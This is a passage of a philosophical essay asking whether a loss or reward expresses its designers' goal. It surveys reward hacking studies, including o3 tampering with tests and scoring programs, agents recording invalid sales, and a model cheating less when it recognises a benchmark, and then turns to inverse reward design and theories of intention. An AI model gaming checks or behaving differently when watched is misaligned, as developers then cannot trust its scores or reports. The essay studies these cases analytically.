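Language models now do something similar on programming tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of those tasks. The model tampered with the tests or the scoring program, or found an existing answer instead of working one out. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder.

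In one case, o3 planned to fetch the correct answer from the scoring program and to interfere with its timing, so that its own program would seem almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The CoastRunners agent had no general knowledge of boats or races, so ignorance could explain what it did. Ignorance doesn't explain o3's plan. (Whether such a model wants reward is a separate question.)

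Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for this behaviour outside programming as well. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. They built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer service agent should send every customer a link to rate its work, but can leave the link out for angry customers. In another, an agent short of its sales quota can reach it by recording invalid sales. Every model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least.

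They also compared four pairs of open models, before and after training that uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, mostly on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In every pair the later model gamed its specifications more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair in which the earlier model had already learned from the outputs of other reasoning models. Across the pairs, the rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect a greater ability to game specifications rather than a greater inclination to do so, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to exploit them.

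Cheating rates vary widely among the models of 2026. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

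In December, the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, each run five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports gaming rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A low cheating rate may be misleading, because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study from November, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, it cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.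 With the same sentence, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

### Which cases bear on the written loss?

In the boat race, OpenAI's training reward was higher for circling than for racing. The gridworld models and Osei's first robot also earned their training reward through behaviour the researchers did not want. These cases support the argument's second premise directly.

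The evidence from METR is less direct because, as METR notes in a footnote, OpenAI had not rewarded o3 in training for its scores from METR's own scoring programs. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat for reward during training and then did the same on tasks that resembled the training ones.

The comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues makes this more plausible, since it links gaming to a particular kind of training. But they leave open whether the models had practised similar exploits in training or had generalised from honest work. If the models had generalised from honest work, training may never have rewarded anything the engineers would have rejected. Although the 0.7% is good evidence about what o3 did on METR's tasks, it is much weaker evidence about the reward OpenAI's engineers wrote.

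Some exploits also leave the formula alone and interfere with how a computer evaluates it. If a task rewards fast, correct programs and the model disables the clock, the rule on paper may be exactly what its author wanted. A reply in the comments on *Specification gaming* treats capturing the concept of the task as part of designing a specification, and treats correct assumptions about the environment and protection from tampering as part of implementing it. When tampering happens during training, the computed reward is high and the result is bad, so the second premise still holds for the reward as implemented. But tampering doesn't show that the engineers described their goal badly.

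In another kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but a model that did well in training pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for finishing, and every training course had its finish line beside a lighthouse. The boat might learn to steer for lighthouses, and on a new course with the lighthouse somewhere else, it would miss the finish. As in the lagoon, the boat would fail to do what the designers wanted, but this time it would get no reward. Unlike gaming, which scores high on the reward formula, misgeneralisation scores low when someone checks it against the same formula, so it is not evidence that the formula differs from what the designers want.

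A correct reward can also fail to teach the right behaviour. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, the agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water, and the observed reward is the same as the intended measure. Most of the models they trained there learned to walk into the water, which they seemed to mistake for the goal. Entering the water ended the episode and avoided the small penalty for each extra step, so training favoured it over wandering without finding anything. The reward still ranked the outcomes correctly, since these models scored poorly and the one run that learned to reach the goal scored close to the maximum.

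### Are intentions too vague for this?

These classifications all depend on what somebody intended, and people's intentions are often vague. A sceptic could say that "gaming" is just a name for successful strategies that someone happened to dislike.

Krakovna and colleagues partly accept this. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. Like the upturned Lego block, it was an unexpected way of achieving the objective that people had set. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a single spectrum and say that there is no objective way to distinguish them. They also point out that researchers who are only testing a learning algorithm may welcome a loophole, because finding it shows that the algorithm works.

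METR had the same difficulty. On some tasks, o3 reliably classified its hacks as in line with the user's intentions. On one programming task, it often tried to read answers from the computer, on the false assumption that they were stored there. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it may not be cheating, since the answers didn't exist. It excluded another task from its analysis because the models kept using forbidden operations, and METR couldn't tell whether they were exploiting a weak check or had forgotten the rule.

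This is a good reason not to rely heavily on exact rates. A figure such as 0.7% depends partly on what someone counts as gaming, and METR warns that it probably missed some cases. But the second premise is only that a system *can* score well and produce unwanted results, and clear cases are enough to show that without a precise boundary. We can tell that a burning boat going around in circles has not won the race without defining good racing. Even as a test of learning algorithms, the result was awkward for OpenAI, because its benchmark was supposed to measure performance on racing games.

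People also seem to agree on many of these intentions even when no one states them exactly. METR gave its tasks to human programmers and paid them more for higher scores. It knows of only one who exploited a task the way the models did, although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

Clearer instructions don't always solve the problem either. METR tried telling o3 to solve one task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. None of these instructions made much difference, and o3 still hacked in most runs. Çağatan and Zhao had more success when they told one of their untrained models to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, though this was less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without that instruction.

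The vagueness of designers' intentions is also a problem for the view that the written loss is their goal. A formula gives every possible behaviour an exact score. OpenAI's researchers probably had no opinion about how many targets a slightly slower finish should be worth, but the game's scoring rules fixed an exact number. If their intention was too vague to determine that number, the score can't have been an exact statement of what they intended.

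### Rejecting the result and patching the reward

When a system games its reward, designers usually reject the result and change the reward. OpenAI's CoastRunners agent scored 20% higher than human players, but OpenAI described the reward as misspecified and suggested learning from human demonstrations, from feedback on the agent's behaviour, or from many similar games. If the team had wanted a high score for its own sake, it would have had no reason to correct the agent.

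OpenAI's statement that it had assumed the score would reflect finishing is evidence that the team wanted more than a high score, but the team made that statement after the event. A sceptic could still argue that the team did want a high score and changed its mind after seeing the boat on fire. In other cases, the evidence of what the designers wanted predates the result. METR designed its tasks to resist cheating before it tested o3 on them. Osei chose the number of delivered patches as the true measure before training any robot, and had already confirmed with the hand-written robots that hiding dirt would score well on the sensor and deliver nothing. A designer who rejects the trained robot for failing to deliver patches is applying a standard chosen before training.

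Osei's patch shows where the correction comes from. Its penalty counts each covered patch, and any dirt still in hand at the end, as a cost of 1. The robot can deal with a patch in only three ways: by covering it, by delivering it, or by picking it up and never delivering it. Each adds 1 to the sensor's total, and each adds 1 to either the deliveries or the cost. So in every episode

gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost

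For the first robot this was 2 = 0 + 2, and for the patched one it was 3 = 2 + 1. The patched reward therefore penalised exactly the difference between what the sensor registered and what Osei wanted. The sensor's score ended at 23 for both robots, so someone who looked only at that score would have seen no problem with the first robot and no improvement in the second.

Developers still have to check the patched reward and, if necessary, change it again. METR warns that if they penalise a model whenever a monitor detects cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It would prefer that developers fix the weakness in the scoring program. METR also says that if the blatant cases disappeared, it would need to look more carefully for subtle ones, which it would have no reason to do if it only wanted fewer detected hacks.

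Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes would cause a catastrophe unless its designers had put a prohibitive amount of information into that objective. Designers would have just as much reason to reject that result as a benign one, but they might have no chance to change the objective.

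When designers patch a reward, they correct it by a standard it failed to capture, so they can't have valued a high score for its own sake. They may still have wanted a high score as a means.

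## Is the loss still the designers' goal as a means?

The most direct reply to the argument uses a principle usually credited to Kant, that whoever wills the end wills the means. On this view, the designers of a spam filter do aim at a low loss, but only as a means, just as someone saving for a house aims at having money. Lowering the loss would then be their goal in a weaker sense, a possibility that step 4 left open.

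The principle proves less than it seems to. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of plans, gives a careful version of it: it is irrational to intend an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and not intend that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that Bratman came to read this as ruling out the combination, so a person can also comply by giving up the end. The rule also covers only means that the person thinks necessary, and no engineer thinks a low average of −log p is necessary for a good spam filter, since the hinge loss might work as well. The designers are committed to this loss because they decided to build the filter by lowering it, so the reply depends on what exactly they aim at after deciding this.

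### The man at the pump

*Intention* (Anscombe 1957) describes a man who moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water into the tank of a house, where it will kill the people inside. Moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people are all descriptions of what he is doing, and he may act intentionally under some of them and not under others. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) gives the example of someone who is typing, preparing a handout and, without knowing it, about to crash the computer.

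Asking "why?" puts the intentional descriptions in order. The man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. Each description gives the intention behind the previous one. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, notes that someone who reasons from an end to the means goes through the same descriptions in reverse.

An engineer's list might begin with typing a command to start a training run. The engineer starts the run to lower the average loss, and lowers the loss to get a filter that makes few errors, so that people can get through their mail. Since lowering the loss is on the list, the engineer does it intentionally, as the reply claims.

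The engineer knows that the run also heats the server room, but the heat isn't on the list. Bratman explains the difference with two bomber pilots, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy. The other bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door. Both expect to kill the children, but only the first pilot intends to, because that pilot's plan depends on their deaths.

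*Contrastive Intentions* sets out some of Bratman's marks of an intention. People who intend something face the problem of how to bring it about, and they are under pressure to rule out options that would prevent it. Bratman adds that they keep track of whether it is happening and adjust what they do. Engineers treat the loss in all three ways. They choose an optimiser that will lower it, avoid settings that would make it diverge, and watch its curve during the run. They don't treat the heat in the server room this way, because it is only a side effect of training.

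Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. Anscombe denies that this answer makes the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that he poisons the household intentionally without intending to. The poisoning is not his goal on either account, though he is surely to blame for it. A company is in a similar position if it keeps rewarding a model for passing tests, knowing that some models will learn to tamper with the tests.

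### The low number and the lowering

*Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney, 2006) describes a standard test on which part of a plan is a means only if it helps to cause the end, or helps to cause a later stage of the plan that does. A low loss doesn't easily pass this test. A low average of −log p on last year's mail doesn't cause the filter to sort tomorrow's mail correctly, because the filter's parameters cause both the low average and the correct sorting.

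The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a similar difficulty about the first pilot. The civilians only have to look dead to demoralise the enemy, so the pilot seems to need only the appearance of death. Delaney answers that something has to produce that appearance, and that this pilot chose killing over, say, holograms. Engineers can similarly answer that something has to produce good parameters, and that they chose a procedure that moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss.

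So the means is the process of lowering the loss, and the low final value is mainly a sign that this process has happened. This also fits policy-gradient training, where designers want each step to go in the right direction and ignore the value the loss reaches.

### Surrogates fit well, early stopping badly

The means-end reply fits surrogate losses very well. Anscombe points out that people can't do one thing in order to achieve another if they accept that the first will prevent the second. This is why calibration theorems matter to designers. A designer who works out that the classifier with the lowest hinge loss misclassifies three of the four points in the earlier example can't go on minimising hinge loss there in order to get few errors.

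Early stopping and flooding fit this view much less well, because designers who use them don't want the training loss to be as low as possible. A defender can say that they want it lower only up to a point, the way a cook wants salt in a soup. This is a fair description of what engineers do, but the loss function has no such point, since it ranks every lower value above every higher one.

For flooding, the defender can point to the altered formula, which the designers do want to minimize, but that answer doesn't help with early stopping. Engineers who stop early aim to lower the loss only as long as this improves the filter, and the formula includes the aim of lowering the loss but not that condition.

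### When the score is high and the race is lost

In specification gaming, designers seem to achieve the means but not the end it was meant to serve. The CoastRunners boat got a high score but raced terribly. If OpenAI's team had a high score as its instrumental goal, it achieved that goal and was wrong only in believing that good racing would follow. If its instrumental goal was a high score earned by racing, the team never achieved it.

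The philosopher Donald Davidson held that people act intentionally when the beliefs and desires that make sense of the action also cause it "in the right way", but he thought it hopeless to spell out what the right way is. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* defends this pessimism and collects the standard cases. In one, a gunman shoots and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample his intended victim to death. In another, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. Both men wanted the death, and their desire led to it, but neither killed intentionally.

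Keil distinguishes three outcomes when something unforeseen interferes with a plan: the plan may fail, the person may adjust and still succeed, or the desired result may come about anyway by an unplanned route. Only the last is a deviant causal chain. The boat is closer to the gunman's case if the desired result is a high score, which was the designers' means, because the score came about by a route nobody had planned. If the desired result is good racing, which was their end, the plan simply failed.

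The comparison is imperfect even there. The gunman's pigs were a fluke, whereas training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so the agent is quite likely to find a loophole within its reach. Engineers who know this can't blame every case like the lagoon on bad luck.

Arguably, the team did reach its instrumental goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it by forgetting about it. This person did what they intended, though not intentionally. By that standard, the team achieved its goal of getting a high score.

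Money for a house is useful whether it comes from wages or an inheritance, but some means are useful only if they come about in a particular way. A student who wants to speak French might set out to pass an exam because studying for it will teach her the language. If she never studies and a clerk passes her by mistake, she is no closer to speaking French, because she wanted the pass as something to work towards. Similarly, OpenAI's team could use the boat's score as a measure of racing only if the agent earned it by racing, so "a high score by way of racing" describes what the team wanted better than "a high score" does.

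Minimising a surrogate loss with a tight guarantee serves the designers' goal, whatever method the engineers use. For example, a mail filter with a nearly minimal hinge loss on new mail makes few avoidable errors. A low loss on the training mail doesn't ensure this, since a filter could achieve it by memorising old messages.

If the goal includes the route, the defender has to say which routes count. Keil objects to defining deviant chains as departures from a plan, because events always depart a little from what people planned, and plans leave most details open. OpenAI's team presumably had no plan about lagoons, and AlphaGo's designers were delighted by move 37 even though it surprised them. The right route therefore has to be something like "by doing the task" rather than the expected one. But to apply that condition, someone must already know what the task is, which is what the reward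 was supposed to specify. The defender can still say that designers aim at a high score as a means, but the aim then includes a condition that is missing from the code.

### Paying for one thing and hoping for another

Employers have the same problem. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a well-known 1975 management article, Kerr (1995) begins by observing that people and animals find out what brings rewards and do that, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else.

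One of Kerr's cases is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, so it counted returned cheques and complaint letters. Customers complained when they received too little but mostly kept quiet when they received too much. Staff often couldn't tell from a doctor's form which of two operations the patient had had. They could write and ask, but the company also measured the share of claims they paid within two days. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

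The company wanted few complaints as a sign of accurate payments, and the staff kept complaints low by overpaying customers. The scoring system rewarded this, but that doesn't mean the company wanted to overpay, because what an employer pays bonuses for may differ from what it wants.

The parallel is limited because employees usually know what the employer hopes for and may care about it, and managers can train them, talk to them or appeal to their professional pride. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) makes this point against the research that followed Kerr, and criticises much of the accounting literature for reducing the reward system to pay plans and treating measurement and reward as enough to produce the desired behaviour. Engineers also have other ways to shape behaviour, such as the choice of training data, but a simple agent like the one in CoastRunners does not know what anyone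 hopes for.

Still, a bonus formula is some evidence of its designers' goal. An outsider who knew that the insurer counted complaints and how its offices worked could reasonably guess that it wanted accurate payments.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017 as a way for a machine to make this kind of guess. They describe an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She writes a reward with dirt paths and lawns in mind, and it works well on them. But if the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered, a robot that optimizes her reward as written may drive into it.

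In the optimal reward problem, the agent was limited, like the short-sighted bird, but here the designer is. Alice has a true reward in mind and writes down one that she expects to produce good behaviour in the settings she is thinking of. She chooses it fairly well but not perfectly, and the robot tries to infer her true reward from what she wrote.

Let φ(ξ) be a list of the features of a route ξ, such as how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A reward is a list of weights on those features, w\* for the true reward and w̃ for the written one, and M̃ is the training environment. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is

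P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\*·φ(ξ) ] )

where the average E is over the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. In words, Alice is likelier to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour would be by her true standard, in the place she had in mind. A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp( β · w\*·φ̃ ) / Z(w\*)

where φ̃ is the average list of features on those routes and Z(w\*) adds up the exponential term over every reward Alice could have written.

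The model treats the written reward purely as a means. It assumes that Alice chose the written reward for the behaviour it would produce in training, so it carries no information about situations that training left out.

### A calculation with and without lava

Suppose the robot earns 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each square of dirt it crosses. There are two hypotheses about what Alice wants: either lava is no worse than dirt (prior probability 80%), or the robot should lose 5 for each square of lava (20%). She can write either version as the reward, and she writes the one that treats lava like dirt. Let β be 1, and let the robot always take the best route under the written reward.

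The training map has no lava, and the best route crosses six squares of dirt. Both versions of the reward send the robot along it, and it is worth 10 − 6 = 4 on either hypothesis. So the probability that Alice writes the version she did is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁴) = ½, whichever hypothesis is true. The probability that lava is harmful is then

0.2 × ½ / (0.2 × ½ + 0.8 × ½) = 0.2

which is exactly what it was before. Her silence about lava tells the robot nothing.

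Now suppose the training map had offered a shortcut across three squares of dirt and one of lava.

| Route | Value if lava is like dirt | Value if lava is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through lava | 6 | 2 |
| Long way round | 4 | 4 |

The reward that Alice wrote sends the robot through the lava. She would write it with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴) ≈ 0.88 if lava is harmless and e²/(e² + e⁴) ≈ 0.12 if it is harmful. Seeing this reward lowers the chance that lava is harmful from 20% to about 3%, because a designer who had seen that map and minded lava would probably have written a different reward.

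Knowing that it doesn't know about lava is not enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose Alice trained the robot on the first map and it meets the shortcut only later. The average value of the shortcut is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, against 4 for the long way round, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route whose worst case is best:

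ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ)

The worst case is 2 for the shortcut and 4 for the long way round, so the robot goes round.

This rule needs a fixed point of comparison. Adding 10 to both values in the right-hand column changes nobody's preferences, but the worst cases become 6 for the shortcut and 4 for the long way round, so the robot takes the shortcut. One remedy is to measure every route against the robot's typical behaviour in training, which here is the long way round. The shortcut is then 2 better on one hypothesis and 2 worse on the other, so its worst case is −2, compared with 0 for the long way round. The researchers compared several remedies, and this one worked best.

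### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava square.

In the simplest version, lava had its own feature, which never appeared in training. The second version imitated reward hacking by using two sensors that agreed about every square in training but disagreed about lava on the test maps, where one classified it as grass and the other as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally often headed for this lava, much as the boat pursued points that no longer corresponded to racing. The inverse-reward-design robot entered lava less often in both versions. In the second, it headed for squares that both sensors classified as the target, because it had no evidence that Alice trusted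 one sensor over the other.

The harder versions had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The cautious robot still mostly avoided the lava when the researchers fitted a reward directly to measurements from dirt, grass and target squares. Every method did worse when they first trained a classifier to identify the terrain and based the reward on its output, partly because the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target.

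These are small worlds, and in some of them the researchers drew the written reward at random instead of asking a person to write one. The model also assumes that designers make unsystematic mistakes, but Kerr's insurer made a systematic one by counting only the errors that customers complain about. The method can't recover a true reward that is missing from its list of candidates. A robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will also avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that robots will need to go back to the designer with questions.

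*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later took this approach, keeping the cautious planning and having the agent ask a person about batches of new environments as it encounters them.

### What if there is no intended reward?

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice has a true reward w\*, which the robot doesn't know. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues similarly treat the true reward as a fixed ranking of outcomes that is too complex to write down exactly, and the written reward as an approximation to it.

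For lava, this is harmless. Alice had never thought about lava, but she would have answered immediately if asked, so it is natural to say that she wanted the robot to stay out of it all along. But she may have no answer when asked how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to spare a bed of seedlings, or she may give one answer on a busy morning and another after talking to the gardener. People's preferences are often clear in familiar situations and unformed elsewhere, and where they are unformed there may be no w\* for the robot to infer. A robot that treats her first answer as a discovery about her true reward could hold her to something she said without much thought.

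*RDA* (2026) defines the problem of reward design without a hidden reward. The designer gives an instruction I, such as a sentence or a video, and a score S measures how well the behaviour of a trained policy matches it. The task is to find

R\* ∈ argmax over R of S( L(E, R), I )

where L(E, R) is the policy that the learning algorithm L produces in environment E from reward R. Here the reward is openly a means, and any formula that leads to the right behaviour is as good as any other. The designer needs only to recognise good behaviour when it appears, which is much easier than ranking every possible outcome in advance. But somebody still has to supply the score, and if it is a formula or another trained model, a policy can game it as the boat gamed its points.

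The objection weakens the theory behind the robot's caution more than the caution itself. A robot that is unsure about seedlings should slow down and ask, whether or not Alice has a hidden preference. But if she has none, she makes up her mind only when the robot asks, so her reply doesn't reveal what she wanted when she wrote the reward. No formula she wrote earlier could have expressed a preference she didn't yet have.

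## Can a goal come from the designers and still differ from what they meant?

A loss or reward can get its content from its designers and still differ from what they meant. Alice wrote her reward, even though it did not match what she wanted. The mismatch doesn't show that whatever goal the reward expresses came from somewhere else, such as the machine.

Suppose a printer's error moves a bridge on a road map a mile upstream, where there is only water. Nobody at the publisher believes there is a bridge there, but the map shows one only because people decided what the symbol stands for and printed it. A smear of mud in the same shape on a rock would not show a bridge. Similarly, a woman who says "left" when she means "right" has still given a direction in English, and a landlord who leaves the word "not" out of a lease has still written a clause that a tenant can read and act on.

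So "whose goal is it?" can mean either where the goal came from or who wants it. A derived goal comes from people's goals but need not match them. The argument's last step allowed that lowering the loss might be the designers' goal in some weaker sense. That could mean that they want it as a means or, in a much weaker sense, that they are its source.

### What a speaker means and what the words mean

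The philosopher Paul Grice, in work that began with his 1957 article "Meaning", separated what a speaker means from what the speaker's words mean. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to affect an audience, such as by producing a belief, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce that effect. A sentence's meaning depends on how a whole community uses it. In one of Grice's examples, a tutor writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. The tutor means that the student is no good at philosophy, though none of the sentences in the reference means that.

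A surrogate loss is a little like that reference. The engineer chooses −log p knowing that it differs from the number of errors, and a colleague who reads the code will gather that the engineer wants few errors. A gamed reward is more like a slip of the tongue. OpenAI's team used CoastRunners points to stand for good racing, and discovered only afterwards that they were also rewarding going in circles in a lagoon. In both cases the conventions of programming give the formula a definite meaning, but its users wanted something else.

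Sutton and Barto call the reward a way of communicating with the agent, but the comparison with speech fails when the agent is a simple learning program. Such a program can't recognise anyone's intentions, so by Grice's standard the engineer doesn't mean anything to it. A driver told to turn left into a solid wall will guess that the speaker misspoke, but a program that adjusts parameters to raise a score won't make that kind of guess. Inverse reward design tries to add this ability.

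Lawyers have argued for much longer about what to do when the wording of a text doesn't match its purpose. In the English case of Whiteley v Chappell (1868), a man had voted in the name of someone who had died. The statute made it an offence to impersonate "any person entitled to vote", and the judges held that he had not committed it because a dead person is not entitled to vote. He had done the kind of thing Parliament wanted to prevent, but the statute's wording didn't cover it.

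In Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States (1892), the US Supreme Court put a law's purpose ahead of its wording. Congress had banned employers from bringing in foreigners under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired an English rector. The court accepted that the wording covered the hiring but held that the law did not apply, because Congress had been trying to keep out cheap manual labour.

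Textualists, such as Justice Antonin Scalia, think the court got this wrong. They think judges should enforce the meaning a reasonable reader would find in the enacted words, because legislators vote on words, often for conflicting reasons, and citizens need to know in advance what the law requires. Purposivists answer that legislators pass laws to achieve something and can't foresee every case. Neither side doubts that the words in Whiteley came from Parliament. It would be very odd to conclude from the gap between those words and what Parliament meant that the statute had a goal of its own, such as letting people vote on behalf of the dead.

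The textualists' reasons don't apply well to rewards. Nobody had arranged their affairs around CoastRunners points, and OpenAI's team had not struck a political bargain over them. Those reasons may justify holding a parliament to its wording, but they don't show that OpenAI's team wanted whatever behaviour earned the most reward.

### What is a loss function for?

A loss may be more like a tool than a sentence, and tools have functions. Philosophers disagree about where those functions come from. In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start with designers. A designer works out a use plan, a series of actions by which people can reach some goal with the object, and passes it on to users. In their view, the object's function is the capacity that makes the plan work, provided people have good grounds for believing the object has that capacity.

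In a 1984 book, Ruth Millikan defined a thing's proper function as, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood helped ancestors with hearts to survive and have offspring. A screwdriver gets its function in the same way, because people keep copying a design that turns screws. Millikan also allows that a brand-new device can get a function from its maker's intention.

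The two theories agree that the function of the spam filter's cross-entropy loss is to produce good filters. This function differs from what the loss measures, and it comes entirely from people. Engineers plan to lower the loss for as long as this reduces errors on held-out mail, and in that plan its job is to steer the parameters towards a filter that sorts mail well. They have also kept reusing the loss because the filters they trained with it sorted mail well.

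CoastRunners is more complicated, because OpenAI took over a score that the game already had. The game's makers presumably gave points for targets to entertain players, whereas OpenAI used the points to train a racer. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) discusses two similar cases from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which someone buys an old-fashioned iron as a doorstop and someone anchors a boat with a mainframe computer. The original designers' intentions are irrelevant to these uses. On Millikan's theory, the score had no history as a way of training racers in this game, so it could have that function only through the OpenAI team's intention. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, the team also needed good grounds for thinking that points would produce racing, and after the lagoon result it plainly had none.

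A trained agent can have a function without performing it. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, points out that a corkscrew's design is enough to explain why it has the function of opening bottles, but not why it actually opens one. If OpenAI's team designed its agent to race, then its function is to race, even when it drives in circles instead.

Someone who watched the boat without knowing about the team might disagree. Vermaas and colleagues point out that an observer can assign purposes and functions to a thing without mentioning a designer, or can explain its purposes by its designer's goals and beliefs. For Dennett, a thing's purpose is the one that best predicts its behaviour, and the best way to predict this boat is to assume that it is for hitting targets. The boat does that perfectly, so it malfunctions only if the description includes people.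 This fits a point that Vermaas and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, that whether an artefact is malfunctioning depends on the intentions of its designers or users. Anyone who calls the circling a failure is therefore judging the boat by a purpose that people gave it.

### Content from outside the machine

A third approach, called externalism, holds that an AI system's states get their content partly from its surroundings. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Her bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but they don't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever compare this to examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable,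 when its value comes from how people use it. They argue that the content of an AI system's output likewise depends on the system's history, its environment and the society around it.

SmartCredit's engineers trained a general-purpose network on millions of old cases until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given. With different training data, the same program might have ended up estimating people's political views.

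Cappelen and Dever warn that philosophers built their externalist theories around human beings. An externalist might hold that Jones's visual experience represents a snake because his ancestors benefited from recognising snakes, but SmartCredit has no ancestors. It does have creators, and Cappelen and Dever list the relation between the contents of its creators' thoughts and the system's own contents as a special question about AI.

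SmartCredit's training loss measured how far its outputs were from the assessors' scores, but the bank presumably cares whether people repay their loans. An externalist can still say that the output 550 is about creditworthiness, because the assessors were judging creditworthiness and the bank uses the number to decide who gets a mortgage. People can therefore determine what an output is about even when the surrogate loss measures something else.

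But a network's history may not settle what its output means. Suppose the assessors unfairly marked down everyone from one part of town and the network learned to do the same. Its low score for Lucie could be a false estimate of her creditworthiness or a true prediction of what the assessors would have written. Cappelen and Dever propose settling such choices by asking what role we want contents to play. Lucie and the bank both treat the score as a judgement of her creditworthiness, which favours reading it as a false estimate.

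The same reasoning suggests an unusual view of some gamed rewards. Suppose a language model's reward is another network's prediction of how people would rate its text, and the model finds nonsense text with a predicted rating of 9.9 out of 10. On an externalist reading, the number still means that people would rate the text very highly, which is false. The reward would then represent something close to what the developers wanted, and the model would game it by causing the other network to make errors.

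The CoastRunners score is harder to call inaccurate, because the game's rules define a point and the boat did earn its points. But the same score would have been badly misleading as an entry in OpenAI's benchmark of racing ability. Externalism doesn't prevent gaming in either case, since training responds to the size of the score whether or not it is accurate.

### Popa's case for derived goals only

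Popa gives what may be the strongest argument that all of an AI system's goals come from people. It starts with a modest definition of agency, under which an agent is distinguishable from its environment and acts in it by itself, according to a goal or norm. The definition doesn't require mental representations, so Popa accepts that some AI systems are agents. Popa then asks who sets the norm.

Popa traces an animal's goals to evolution and an AI system's goals to the people who research, design and approve it. Popa applies this even to artificial organisms that could reproduce. Scientists might build them that way because it used fewer resources than making each generation from scratch, and the offspring would then exist for the sake of the research project. A system may behave as if it follows a goal, but in Popa's view the goal belongs to the people behind the system.

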